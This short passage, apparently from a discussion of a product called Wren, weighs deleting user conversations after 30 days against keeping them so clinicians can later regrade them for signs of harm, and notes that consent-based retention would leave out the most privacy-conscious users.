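Deletion is a harder problem because erasing conversations after 30 days leaves less for a thief or a court to obtain, but also prevents anyone from regrading them when clinicians find a new sign of harm in month six. Wren could keep version numbers, flags and survey scores for years, and keep the text only for users who agree. Later investigations would then leave out the people most worried about their privacy, some of whom may have confided the most.
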